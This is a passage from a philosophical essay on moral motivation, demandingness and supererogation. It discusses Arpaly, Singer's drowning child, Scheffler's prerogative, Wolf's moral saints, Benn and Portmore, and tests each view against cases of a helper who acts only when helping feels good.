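Some readers take Stocker's argument as a reason to prefer *virtue ethics*, the family of theories that explain right action through good character. Barry (2016), in *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement*, takes up Simon Keller's objection that virtue ethics has the same problem. Annas, for instance, explains why an act is right by saying that it is brave, generous or fair. If Smith had said that he came because it was the generous thing to do, you would hardly have been more pleased. A defender of virtue ethics can answer that a generous man thinks about the patient rather than about whether his act is generous.

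Bernard Williams's example of the husband who has "one thought too many" began as a reply to the philosopher Charles Fried. Fried imagined a man who could save only one of two people in equal danger, one of them his wife. Fried thought it absurd to demand that the man toss a coin, and he looked for a principle that would allow the man to choose his wife. Williams objected to bringing in a principle at all. The wife might hope that the thought that she was his wife would be enough to move him.

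Williams (1981), in *Moral luck*, argued more broadly that Kantian moral philosophy describes people as detached agents who could step back from their own attachments, and so neglects what makes each of them a particular person. On his view, deep attachments give people a reason to care about their lives at all, and will sometimes conflict with an impartial standard. His objection is therefore harder for a Kantian to meet than Stocker's. A Kantian can answer some of Stocker's complaint by keeping duty in the background as a secondary motive while affection moves the visitor. But Williams's objection still applies if the husband has to consult that motive before he dives in.

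In both cases the people already love or like each other, so Smith's friend and the wife had reason to expect affection. The drunk man has no such expectation, and he loses nothing if the woman who calls the ambulance is thinking "I ought to". People often feel no affection for strangers, and without duty perhaps nothing would move them to help. So the two arguments may not extend to the help that the feeling-dependent helper refuses.

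Stocker would probably reject so sharp a limit. He counts fellow feeling and community, along with love and friendship, among the goods that depend on valuing the other person. Strangers also notice how people help them, and someone who gets a meal from a volunteer who plainly finds him repellent may feel humiliated. But this shows at most that warm help is better than cold help. The man in the street can still reasonably prefer someone who makes the call coldly over a warm-hearted woman who has gone home.

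### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Stocker and Williams do not make clear what would be a good motive for helping a stranger if duty is too cold and there is no affection. Arpaly argues that a person earns credit by acting for the reasons that make an act right, which is one half of Isserow's later view. A man who calls an ambulance because somebody is in danger meets this condition, even if he does not think about duty or feel any warmth.

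Arpaly argues that Kant's shopkeeper would deserve no credit for doing right even in a world where an invisible hand made the profit motive always produce right acts. He would still do right by accident, even though his motive was reliable. She compares him to a man who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read an excellent novel.

Wanting to do the right thing doesn't guarantee credit either. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Although he acts from duty, he deserves no praise, because Tamara's being Jewish is morally irrelevant to whether killing her is wrong.

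Huckleberry Finn is the reverse case. He believes that helping his friend Jim escape is theft from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he decides that he is a bad boy. Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely soft-hearted and could not bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that if this is the whole explanation, Huck does right by accident. But she prefers the reading that months with Jim have led Huck to perceive him as a full human being. Huck even apologises to Jim, which his society would have thought absurd. He never puts his perception of Jim into words, but it makes him reluctant to turn Jim in. Jim's humanity is also what makes helping him right, so on this reading Huck acts for the right reason without knowing it.

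A Kantian might answer that Huck was lucky to have Jim as his companion. Arpaly notes that Twain made it easy for Huck, because Jim shares his language, ignorance and superstitions. If Huck would not have protected a fugitive he disliked, he begins to resemble the woman who carries shopping for a cheerful neighbour. Arpaly relies here on the depth of Huck's concern. She compares him with Joseph Goebbels, who recorded attacks of compassion for the victims of the Nazi regime and regarded them as weakness. She imagines that Goebbels, tired after a long day, once gave in and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he did so for the same reason as Huck, his compassion was so shallow that it normally gave him little trouble, while Huck's overcame everything he had learned about right and wrong.

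For Arpaly, then, how much credit people deserve depends partly on how strong their concern is. She describes three people who give to others. One would go on helping through a severe depression. Another, whom Arpaly calls benevolence's "fair-weather friend", helps as long as nothing serious is troubling her. The third gives when a charity phones on a Sunday morning, if her credit card is within reach of the bed. All three may act for moral reasons, just as two people may both go to the gym for their health although one cares about it more, but they deserve different amounts of praise.

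Arpaly too would give the feeling-dependent helper credit in case A only if the neighbour's need moved her. Even then the credit would be small, because her concern is weak if a bad smell can stop her from helping. A woman who would also have helped a rude man deserves more. If the helper instead acts in order to feel good, she would earn no credit even if she were trained to feel good only about right acts, because she would then be like the shopkeeper in the invisible-hand world.

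She may even need to notice her neighbour's difficulty to get her pleasure, and still deserve no credit. In a parallel case from Isserow, Arthur is about to feign illness to avoid helping his friend Bert move house. He then learns that Bert's new housemate is an influential figure in his own industry, and he rushes over to impress her. Bert's need for help matters to Arthur only as an opportunity. A person deserves credit for responding to somebody's need only if that need matters to her for its own sake.

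The gift to the clinic is harder to assess. Three months' pay is a lot to give, which suggests deep concern, since Arpaly holds that the more a person cares about something, the more it takes to stop her. But Arpaly denies that strong feeling is the same as deep concern. When she is thirsty, she feels her desire for a drink more intensely than her concern for her friends, yet she cares more about her friends. One of her examples resembles case C. After an illness, Flaubert's Madame Bovary sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but she drops her charity when the next lover arrives. Arpaly thinks that Bovary was in love with the romance of morality. The doctor's talk may have produced the same sort of infatuation.

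But a sudden change can also be real. Arpaly imagines a teacher who reads a novel and, from then on, cares deeply about students he used to ignore. Being new does not make his devotion shallower. We wait to see whether it lasts only because we cannot observe its depth directly. Even then the evidence is imperfect, since a fair-weather friend can seem devoted for years if nothing goes wrong. So nobody at the doctor's talk could have told whether the gift came from concern or from a passing mood, and perhaps the giver could not tell either.

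### Heroes with ordinary virtues

Annas applies an Aristotelian view of character to people who do far more than most. Her examples include Nelson Mandela, who came out of a long imprisonment without bitterness, and the people of Le Chambon, a small French town that sheltered Jews during the German occupation. She also uses Urmson's soldier with the grenade.

Annas argues that theories that begin with required and forbidden acts have trouble with moral heroes. Urmson said that if the soldier who throws himself on a grenade survived, only excessive modesty could make him claim that he had only done his duty. But real heroes often say this, and Annas thinks it strange to admire them as models while dismissing their account of what they did. Theories that require everyone to do the morally best act can accept that account, but they imply that almost everybody else is a moral failure.

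Annas's solution depends on two kinds of hero from Homer's *Iliad*. Achilles, the son of a goddess, surpasses everyone as a fighter. Hector never wanted the war, but he defends his city and his family knowing that he will not survive a fight with Achilles. Annas thinks that moral heroes are like Hector. They have ordinary virtues and keep them when circumstances become terrible. Under the occupation, the people of Le Chambon stayed as brave and decent as they had been before, while many others did not. We should learn from them how to keep our own virtues when our lives get hard, and we don't need to go looking for danger.

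Annas holds that virtue depends on the reasons a person responds to and how readily she responds, not on how many good deeds she does. If one woman performs one generous act and another performs six, and each does exactly what her situation calls for, the second is no more virtuous. Annas also says that a generous person learns to recognise when giving money is not enough and somebody needs her time and effort. Someone who helps only when it feels good falls short here, because she could not keep behaving decently through ten unpleasant minutes.

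Annas follows Aristotle in saying that virtuous people act without having to fight down opposing feelings, but nothing she reports about Le Chambon shows that its people were free of such conflict. Some may have been terrified and longed to send the refugees away. If they sheltered them anyway, most of us would not consider them less virtuous for having had those feelings, and Aristotle's remarks on courage suggest that he need not either.

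The other difficulty is that if the people of Le Chambon were right to say that they did what anyone should do, their neighbours who turned refugees away seem to have done wrong. Annas says that we are not in a position to blame these neighbours, because extreme situations bring many pressures. That is a reason for leniency, but it leaves open whether morality required people to shelter refugees at the risk of death. As a possible compromise, Arpaly suggests that morality may require such acts, but that they take such rare moral concern that a person who fails to perform them shows hardly any indifference and deserves little blame.

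### What character can tell us about an act

Arguments from character are strong against the kind of person who helps only when it feels good, because character includes what someone would do in situations she never faces.

Real people are harder to judge than imagined ones. Arpaly cites psychological experiments and everyday examples to show that deep concern does not make behaviour very predictable. A corrupt lawyer may return a borrowed book more promptly than an activist who has devoted her life to global justice. So if we saw a real woman walk past a drunk man once, we could not infer that she helps only when it feels good. She might have been frightened, or on her way to a sick child. The imagined case avoids this problem because it stipulates her disposition.

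A steady record does not prove good character. Arpaly describes Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. His record is evidence of good character if it comes from devotion to his students, but it is little evidence if it comes from a blind work ethic that he would also have shown as the manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory. If Steve teaches one day despite a severe migraine, he earns special credit because the effort expresses his devotion, however many classes he taught before. On this view, character affects the worth of a single act only through the concern that the act expresses.

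A single act can deserve praise even if the person who does it is not good. Aristotle sets a stricter condition, that the act come from a firm character, and under it someone who helps only when it feels good never deserves full credit. But he also thinks that people become good by doing good acts, so he has reason to value acts that don't yet meet his condition.

Appeals to character give less help with the separate question of whether an act is required. In case B, we can say what a decent woman would have felt and done, but in case D we would first have to know whether a good woman would agree to nurse the man. Two generous people might answer differently, even if both enjoy helping others. To decide between their answers, we need to know how much one person can fairly ask another to give up.

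## Arguments that helping must sometimes be costly

In case D, the feeling-dependent helper declines to nurse a dying colleague. Her critics may think his need was great enough to require her to spend months of unpleasant evenings caring for him. Some may also think a good deed deserves no credit unless the doer gives something up for it. People often make these claims together, but only the one about need is defensible.

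Calling an ambulance in case B is the clearest duty of her week, because the man could die. If sacrifice made an act moral, it would hardly matter whether she called, since the call and the wait take ten minutes. If she had left her phone in her pocket and walked two miles to get help at a police station, she would have made a bigger sacrifice but done something worse, because he would have waited longer for help.

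In case D, suppose a hospice offers the colleague a bed and he prefers its nurses to her. Nursing him at home would take as many of her evenings as before, but she would have much less reason to do it. If there is no hospice, the burden on her is the same and her refusal is much harder to defend. The reason to help therefore comes from his need, and the burden counts against helping. A sacrifice can show how much a person cares, but that does not make it worth seeking. The difficult question is how much someone can be required to sacrifice to meet another person's need.

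### Singer and the drowning child

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that most people in rich countries have a duty to give far more than they do to people in need. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but all donors together had given about £65 million.

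1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving money to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death, and most of them could give a great deal before they sacrificed anything of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give a great deal, and it is wrong not to.

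Singer does not defend the first premise, and tells readers who reject it that they need not read on. The argument depends mostly on the second. A sacrifice of comparable moral importance, as he defines it, means causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. He also offers a moderate version of the second premise, on which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

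To illustrate the moderate version, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He argues that he ought to wade in, because getting his clothes muddy is insignificant and the child's death would be very bad. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) reports that his students unanimously accept an obligation to rescue the child, even if they would also miss their first class.

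The two versions differ on when a giver may stop. Under the strong version, she must give until giving more would cause her or her dependents as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave her almost as poor as a refugee. Under the moderate version, she may perhaps stop earlier, but she still may not buy new clothes just to look well dressed while other people starve. Singer thought the strong version was correct and offered the moderate one because he considered it undeniable. In a later postscript, he conceded to a critic, John Arthur, that the moderate version is too weak, since a person could think being fashionable is morally significant without being obviously irrational.

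Singer's principle takes no account of distance or of how many other people could help. If someone can help both, a Bengali whose name they will never know counts as much as a neighbour's child ten yards away. Singer rejects the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in comfortable circumstances gave that much. He answers that nobody would have to give more if everyone did give £5, but they do not, so a larger gift will prevent more suffering.

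Singer does not discuss moods, but his principle gives them no weight either. The children in case C need treatment just as much if the doctor gives a dull talk. Singer grants that we are more likely to help a person we have met, but denies that this shows whom we ought to help. Psychologists have found in experiments on giving that our feelings depend on how near and vivid a need is. They also depend on whether we slept well. A person who waits for the right feeling will therefore pass over many needs as serious as the ones that move her.

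If Singer is right, the feeling-dependent helper also did less in case C than she seemed to. Most people would say her gift of three months' pay went beyond duty. Singer would probably call it part of what she owed, because the clinic could use the money for something far more important than whatever she would have bought with it. He thinks people usually draw the line between duty and charity in the wrong place, though he leaves open whether some other acts go beyond duty. To show that his conclusion is less eccentric than it sounds, he quotes Aquinas, who held that whatever people have in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor. So although Aquinas distinguishes commandments from counsels, he does not treat all almsgiving as optional.

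### Is giving to charity like saving a child?

Many critics agree with Singer that we must save the child in the pond, but deny that this settles what we owe to distant strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* lists several differences between the cases. The child is close by, you can see who will benefit, and you are the only person who can help. The rescue also happens once, while a donor who saves one person from famine immediately faces another person who needs help.

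Any one of these differences may look trivial, but some philosophers think that together they support a special duty of rescue. Suppose you come across a drowning child while hurrying to make a donation that will save two lives, but only if you make it now. If saving the child were just one way of doing good, you would have to leave the child and save the two. Many people think that would be wrong. If they are right, the duty to rescue is separate from, and stronger than, the general duty to help, and Singer cannot derive a strong duty to give from his pond example.

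This reply weakens the claim that the helper owed the clinic three months' pay. But the man in case B is a few feet away from her, and nobody else is there to help. He is in the same position as the child in the pond, so Singer's critics have as much reason as Singer to condemn her for walking on.

### The demandingness objection

Singer accepts that, with so much preventable suffering in the world, we ought to be working full time to relieve it, resting only as much as we need to stay effective. The *demandingness objection* is that a moral theory must be wrong if it requires such large sacrifices. Critics usually aim it at *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results, counting everyone's good equally. On this view it is wrong to spend an evening watching television if you could do more good at a food bank, and wrong to go to the food bank if you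 could do still more good delivering medical aid abroad. It also requires you to give up your life if that would save two strangers. Shelly Kagan (1984), who does not share the objection, describes the ordinary conviction behind it, that some sacrifices are meritorious but not required.

The same difficulty arises outside consequentialism. The philosopher W. D. Ross believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he thought that when none of these applied we must do as much good as we can, which also leaves very little free time.

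Singer replies that the objection reveals a fault in our ordinary standards, not in his argument. Most people are somewhat selfish, so we should expect them to fall short of what they ought to do, and this is no evidence that they need not do it. This is a fair answer to someone who only points out that people do not live this way. It is less convincing against someone who has thought carefully about a particular sacrifice, such as dying to save two strangers, and still judges it optional. Singer relies on the same kind of considered judgement when he asks us to agree about the pond.

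Other philosophers have tried to weaken the duty to do good. One proposal is that a person has to do only a reasonable amount, perhaps two thirds of the good she could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this allows her to leave good undone even when she could do it by pushing a button. It may also require her to die to save three or four people if she could have saved six. Liam Murphy proposed that nobody has to do more than she would if everyone did their share. But then if two people could save a life by paying $10 each and one refuses, the other has no duty to pay the full $20. Neither proposal takes account of how much the helper has to sacrifice, which was the original reason for wanting to weaken the duty.

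### Scheffler's formula

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed a *prerogative*, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than an impartial view would. Whether it applies depends on how much a person would sacrifice by doing the best act. If M is this extra weight, she may do something else she prefers, as long as other people lose no more than M times that sacrifice as a result.

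Suppose M is 5 and the best act would reduce her well-being by 100 units. If others would gain 400, she may decline, because 400 is less than five times 100, and if she does it anyway she goes beyond duty. If they would gain 600, she must do it. A consequentialist would require the act in both cases, because both gains exceed 100. Scheffler's rule would too if M were 1, and as M grows without limit, the rule comes closer to letting people ignore everyone else.

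She must compare her choice with every better act open to her, so the rule can require some help without requiring the most helpful act. Suppose a small gift would cost her 20 and bring other people 200, while a large one would cost her 100 and bring them 400. She must give at least the small gift, because it does ten times as much good as it costs her. But she may stop there, because the large gift would cost her another 80 and add only 200, which is less than the required five times the extra cost.

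Under this rule, the helper's dislike of an act matters only as part of the burden of doing it. In case B, she may multiply the unpleasantness of her disgust by five, but to be excused she would still have to claim that ten minutes of it were at least a fifth as bad for her as dying would be for him. Enjoyment makes an act less of a burden, so it tends to turn help into a duty. In case A, she loses nothing by carrying the shopping, and multiplying her loss by five makes no difference, so the rule requires her to carry it. Many people would find that too strict.

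The verdict in Case D depends on M. If nursing the man would leave her worse off by 100 and him better off by 400, she may refuse when M is 5 but not when it is 3. So we can use the rule to judge whether she did wrong only if we know the correct value of M, and nobody does. Scheffler calls the mathematical precision of his proposal "wholly artificial", and he leaves open how much extra weight people may give themselves and whether some sacrifices are too great ever to be required.

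He defends a prerogative because he thinks people should be able to pursue their own projects and relationships out of proportion to their importance from an impartial standpoint. This supports some number greater than 1, but it does not favour 5 over 3 or 50. The alternative is to infer the number from judgements about cases, but different cases support different numbers. Kagan observes that most of us think we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If death is a loss of 10,000 units and losing the money is a loss of 10, then M must be at least 1,000. But an M of 1,000 would also let a person refuse an inconvenience of 1 unit that would spare a stranger a loss of 1,000, a tenth as bad as death, which hardly anyone would accept. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* rejects fixed multiples altogether, so philosophers disagree about the form of the rule as well as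 the number.

Kagan also objected that if a person may let a stranger die to keep $10,000, then by the same calculation she may kill her rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replied that the sacrifices differ. If she spares her uncle, she gives up money that would have come with horror, self-loathing and the risk of prison, whereas if she pays to save the stranger, she loses money she already has. But a murderer without a conscience might not mind any of this, so Scheffler considers adding a ban on harming people for one's own ends. With that ban, M would measure only how much help a person may refuse.

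### What inaction costs the person in need

The demandingness objection is based on what people would lose by helping. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, David Sobel asks why it does not also take into account what others lose when they are not helped. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Most people think a morality that required Joe to give up a kidney would be too demanding. But if morality permits him to refuse, he may let Sally die, and she would lose more by dying than he would by giving up a kidney.

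If only the size of the loss mattered, Sally would have the stronger complaint. People who side with Joe must already believe that a loss morality requires someone to bear is worse than an equal loss it merely allows to happen to someone. That belief may be true, but it is a reason to reject consequentialism in its own right, and the demandingness objection presupposes it. Sobel makes the same point about Scheffler. When M is 5, the rule excuses one person from a loss of 100 and leaves someone else with a loss of 400.

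Sobel also considers the complaint that consequentialists never let us off duty, and imagines granting everyone a "Morality Reduced Weekend". But people who get no help would still live diminished lives during those weekends. He adds that the burdens of helping fall mostly on people who are well off, while the burdens of not helping fall mostly on people who are badly off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that a duty is demanding on the person who has it, so only her costs are relevant, just as a ban on killing is demanding on somebody who could save his own life only by killing. This explains how philosophers use the word "demanding", but not why costs to the person with the duty should matter more than the larger costs to the person she could help, which was Sobel's question. Joe's defenders can still answer that his body and his life are his own, and that Sally's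 need does not give her a right to them. But then they are relying on Joe's rights rather than the size of his sacrifice.

Sobel's argument rules out a common defence of refusing to help. In case D, the helper cannot defend her refusal just by pointing out how much of a burden nursing her colleague would have been, because he could point to how much he lost. The argument does not prove that she must nurse him, or that Joe must give up a kidney.

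### Crisp on how much we would really lose

Roger Crisp thinks that people misjudge both what morality requires and how much they would have to sacrifice to do it. His popular essay *Can You Really Do More than What Duty Requires?* discusses people who pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities through Giving What We Can. Nobody would blame them for stopping there, and most people would praise somebody who gave half. Crisp suspects that treating the larger gift as optional has helped people to excuse themselves, because a person who knows what is morally best and chooses something less looks morally lazy. His claim about present needs does not depend on solving the puzzle of how an act could be best and yet optional.

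He accepts that each of us has reason to care about our own happiness, but he claims that so many people are in serious need that our reasons to help often outweigh our reasons to keep our money. For example, he thinks that he should give up a better television if a charity could use the money to save somebody's sight. He also thinks that if billionaires could end world poverty by giving away half their wealth, they should do it immediately.

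Crisp adds that once people have enough health and money, friendship, family and meaningful activity matter most in their lives, and these depend little on further wealth. If so, large gifts reduce well-off donors' well-being less than they fear. This is awkward for anyone who relies on a prerogative. Suppose a donor expects a gift to lower her well-being by 100 units, but it really lowers it by 20. With M at 5, she must give whenever other people would gain more than 100 units, not 500 as she had thought.

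His point applies much better to money than to time. Nursing the man in case D would take the helper's evenings away from her friends and family, which Crisp thinks matter most. She might therefore owe the clinic a large part of her salary but not owe her colleague months of care, although the gift elated her and the nursing repelled her. The difference would come from how much good each kind of help does and how much she gives up to provide it.

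### Wolf's moral saints

Perhaps the trouble with very demanding moralities is that they would make people worse company. In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. She describes two kinds. The *Loving Saint* is happy when other people are happy, and gladly devotes himself to them. The *Rational Saint* wants the same things as everyone else but gives them up because he thinks morality matters more.

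Wolf argues that both kinds of saint would lack much that we rightly admire. A saint who spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for the charity Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Some admirable qualities also conflict with being a saint. A sarcastic wit requires some resignation to human failings, while a saint has to look for the best in people. A saint might happen to be good at golf and use it to win a donation, but he could not value golf for its own sake.

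Wolf thinks morality narrows a life differently from other consuming ambitions, such as an Olympic swimmer's, because it claims authority over a person's other desires as well as competing with them. If the Loving Saint gives up his fishing trip without regret, she doubts that he ever loved fishing. The Rational Saint does love it but never lets himself go fishing, and she suspects him of something like self-hatred. She concludes that we can judge lives from a point of view of individual perfection as well as from the moral one, and that it is not always better to be morally better.

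Critics have questioned whether real saints resemble Wolf's. Adams (1984) replies in *Saints* that the people we first think of as saints have intensely interested almost everyone who dealt with them. He says they have been controversial but rarely dull, and that there are joys only saints can know. *Hip to Be Square* rejects Wolf's definition as too simple for such complex people. It also objects that if her Rational Saint and Loving Saint really differ, she should have argued against each separately, since a fault in the first need not be a fault in the second.

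Adams's reply is strong against the charge that saints are dull. But a charismatic saint may still have no time to play the oboe, so Wolf can keep her claim that devotion crowds out other good things. It is less clear what that claim implies about duty. Wolf says it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa is morally better than Katharine Hepburn. She also says her argument should not move a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, because a more rounded life brings one person and her neighbours very little happiness compared with what she could do for the sick and the starving. But Wolf holds that any plausible moral theory needs some idea of the supererogatory, or what is good but not required, because even from the moral point of view we have reason to want people to live lives that are not morally perfect.

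The feeling-dependent helper might welcome Wolf's view, since she also resists letting morality dominate her life. She resembles the Loving Saint in helping gladly, but his gladness does not fail when the person in need is drunk and abusive. Wolf, however, defends people who miss some chances to do good because they are reading novels or learning the oboe, and waiting ten minutes for an ambulance would not have stopped the helper from doing either.

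### Benn on requiring perfection

In *The Enemy of the Good* (2018), Claire Benn argues that a morality that required the best would fail by its own standard. Her argument is about what happens to people who believe that anything short of the best is wrong. Before making it, she rejects another argument, that obligation takes away our freedom. Somebody who promised a friend a lift home may drive her because he fears her anger, but he may also do it because he promised and she has no other way to get home. If he does it for the second reason, he acts freely, although he had no acceptable alternative.

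She compares them to psychological perfectionists, who set themselves excessively high standards and judge themselves harshly. A perfectionist giving a talk thinks it has to be perfect, and expects disaster or disgrace if it is not. Her failures weigh on her far more than her successes, much as one murder outweighs all the times a person killed nobody. Researchers have found that perfectionists tend to be anxious and depressed. They put tasks off, abandon them halfway or avoid them, so they often do worse than they would with lower standards. Some religious believers suffer from *scrupulosity*, an excessive fear of sin that can interfere even with their religious life.

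Benn predicts similar behaviour from people who think they must always do what is morally best. They might avoid hearing about suffering, or refuse to make promises for fear of adding to their duties. Someone who feels obliged to find the most effective charity might spend so long comparing charities that she never gives. Benn's remedy comes from therapy, where perfectionists learn to accept work that is good enough while still trying to do better. People who strive without dreading failure tend to achieve more and be less anxious. The moral equivalent is to believe that some good acts go beyond duty.

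The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies Benn cites tested people who had adopted a maximising moral theory. It concerns students, patients and believers with perfectionist habits, and much of it is correlational. Still, Giving What We Can, whose founders were inspired by Singer, also warns that taking his drowning child example too literally can lead to guilt and then inaction. Its pledge asks people for a tenth of their income instead of everything they could spare, and by its own count 11,189 people have taken it.

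Even if Benn's prediction is correct, it may show only what people should believe. A theory is *self-effacing* if it tells us to believe some other theory because believing that one would lead us to do more good. A self-effacing theory could still be true. Benn acknowledges this and replies that people should still believe in supererogatory acts. Some philosophers hold that what we are required to do depends partly on which rules it is best for people to accept. If they are right, her argument shows that supererogatory acts exist.

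Singer had considered an older argument of this kind from Henry Sidgwick and Urmson, who thought that if a moral code is too demanding, people will stop obeying even its basic rules. Singer answered that expectations change what people can manage. Giving half sounds absurd in a society where a rich man who gives 5 per cent seems very generous, but it might not in one that expected more. He also thought that such worries affect only what we should demand of others, not what we ought to do ourselves. Benn's argument is harder to dismiss this way, because a person's excessive demands on herself may stop her from helping.

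Benn says that people must be able to achieve what we require of them, but not how much we should require. Her remedy might excuse the helper in case D, since few people could nurse every lonely, bad-tempered acquaintance through a final illness. It would not excuse the helper in case B, because almost anyone with a phone can call an ambulance and wait ten minutes.

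## How an act can be morally best and still optional

Benn's argument gives people a reason to believe that some good acts go beyond duty, but a helpful belief can still be false. If giving the clinic three months' pay was morally better than keeping the money, we need to know why the feeling-dependent helper was free to keep it. The same question arises about Urmson's soldier with the grenade.

### The soldier and the grenade

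*Saints and Heroes* (1958) describes a soldier who is practising with his squad when a live grenade slips from someone's hand, and who dies protecting the others. His act was not wrong, and it was not merely permitted, like choosing tea over coffee, because he deserves moral praise for it. So anyone who sorts all acts into the required, the permitted and the forbidden has to say that it was his duty.

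In *The Supererogatory and How Not to Accommodate It*, Archer finds two arguments in Urmson's article that the soldier had no duty to throw himself on the grenade. The first is that other people may legitimately demand that a person do his duty, but nobody could have told the soldier that he ought to do this, and no officer could decently have ordered him to. The second is that people who fail in their duty without an excuse deserve blame, but nobody could have reproached the soldier if he had stayed where he was.

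Few people would blame the soldier even if he calmly thought of his small daughter and took cover. This is a problem for a critic who says that we don't reproach him because his terror excuses him. The link between duty and demands is easier to question. A man may do wrong by breaking a promise to his sister, yet a stranger who demanded that he keep it would be meddling. Urmson can reply that the sister may demand it, whereas not even the men whose lives are at stake may demand that a comrade die for them.

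Both tests fit the helper's week. Anyone who saw the drunk man could have demanded that she call an ambulance, and could have blamed her if she had walked on, but not even the doctor who runs the clinic could have demanded that she give three months of her pay.

Urmson concluded that morality has two levels. Duty is the minimum people need from one another to live together, so they can put it into rules and demand it like a debt. Above duty are ideals, such as the one that leads a doctor to volunteer in a plague-ridden city. He hardly used the word "supererogation", but he did count ordinary kindness and generosity as going beyond duty, and later philosophers used the word for everything from dying for strangers to doing a favour. Thirty years later, in an article on the philosopher R. M. Hare, Urmson still believed in saintly and heroic acts but regretted the blanket term. He had a point,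 because a small favour may be optional for a different reason than a great sacrifice.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose that the helper can either keep her money or give it to the clinic. Each of these claims is plausible.

1. Giving is morally better than keeping the money, because moral reasons favour it.
2. People must do what moral reasons most support.
3. Giving is optional.

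If giving is morally better and people must do what moral reasons most support, then she must give, and giving is not optional. The three claims therefore cannot all be true, a problem philosophers call the *paradox of supererogation*. Anyone who believes in supererogatory acts has to reject the claim that people must do what moral reasons most support, because the other two claims, that the act is morally better and that it is optional, describe what a supererogatory act is. Heyd calls the rejected claim the "good-ought tie-up". The legal philosopher Joseph Raz expressed its appeal by asking, "How can one be permitted to refrain from action which is required by reason?"

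Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, use an example from Philippa Foot to show how naturally people infer that an act is required because it is best. You own a scarce drug. An acquaintance, Alex, needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people think you must save the five, and they seem to infer this from the fact that saving five is better. Now suppose Alex owns the drug and needs it herself. Giving it away would still save more lives, but few people think she has to. This permission has a limit, since she may not use the drug to cure her own headache if giving it away would save a million people.

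The simplest way to explain how an act can be morally best and still optional is to say that morality requires only what is good enough. Michael Slote and Thomas Hurka have proposed versions of this view, on which an act is permissible if it is better than some baseline. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz tests the view on a case from Joe Horton. Two people are trapped in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, hold open a small escape route and save one of them, or hold open a bigger one and save both. Either rescue will crush both your arms. Most people think you may do nothing, because losing the use of both arms is a terrible sacrifice. But if you are going to make that sacrifice, it would be wrong to let one person die for no reason.

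A baseline that permits saving nobody cannot forbid saving only one, because saving one is better. Muñoz concludes that we cannot tell which acts are permissible by ranking them from worst to best and drawing a line. Permissibility must depend on something besides how good the act is.

### Raz's permission to set reasons aside

Raz distinguishes reasons for or against doing something from reasons about whether to act on those reasons, which he calls *second-order* reasons. For example, an employee who has agreed to leave a decision to her manager has a reason not to act on her own opinion, however good it is.

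According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that people who could make a sacrifice for others often have a second-order permission to disregard the reasons for making it. The children's needs may give the helper a conclusive reason to make her gift. But her interest in pursuing her own goals permits her to leave those needs out of her decision. If she acts on them anyway, she goes beyond duty.

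This account correctly implies that the gift is both best supported and optional. But it does not explain why the helper lacks this permission in case B. She has an interest in pursuing her own goals that evening too, but she may not disregard the man in the street. Heyd objects that Raz plays down what is good about going beyond duty by treating it mainly as something a person has permission not to do.

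### Portmore's two rankings

Douglas Portmore ranks a person's options twice, once by her moral reasons alone and once by all her reasons, including self-interested ones. Portmore (2003), in *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation*, argues that when looking after herself is morally worse but better all things considered from her own position, she may do either. He develops the idea in *Dual-Ranking Act-Consequentialism*. On his view, an option is wrong only if some other option is better both morally and all things considered.

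Some invented numbers show how this works. In the table, the overall score is the sum of the other two.

| Case | Option | Moral score | Score for oneself | Overall score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Keep the money | 0 | 10 | 10 | Allowed |
| C | Give it to the clinic | 8 | 0 | 8 | Allowed |
| B | Walk past the drunk man | 0 | 2 | 2 | Wrong |
| B | Call an ambulance and wait | 100 | 0 | 100 | Required |

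Giving ranks above keeping morally, by 8 to 0, but below it overall, by 8 to 10. Since neither option ranks higher both ways, both are allowed, and giving is supererogatory because it is morally better. In case B, waiting with the man ranks above walking on, both morally and overall, so she must wait. Her disgust and her wish to get home count for something, but they would have to count for at least 100 to excuse her.

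Under this rule, an optional sacrifice can become a duty when circumstances change. If an epidemic raised the moral score of the gift from 8 to 12, giving would beat keeping on both rankings and she would have to give. Scheffler's prerogative has the same effect, but Portmore gets there by denying that moral reasons always override other reasons. Some readers will find it odd that a non-moral reason can help determine what morality requires. Portmore replies that the tie-up depends on the opposite assumption, that a person's own interests make no difference to what she must do.

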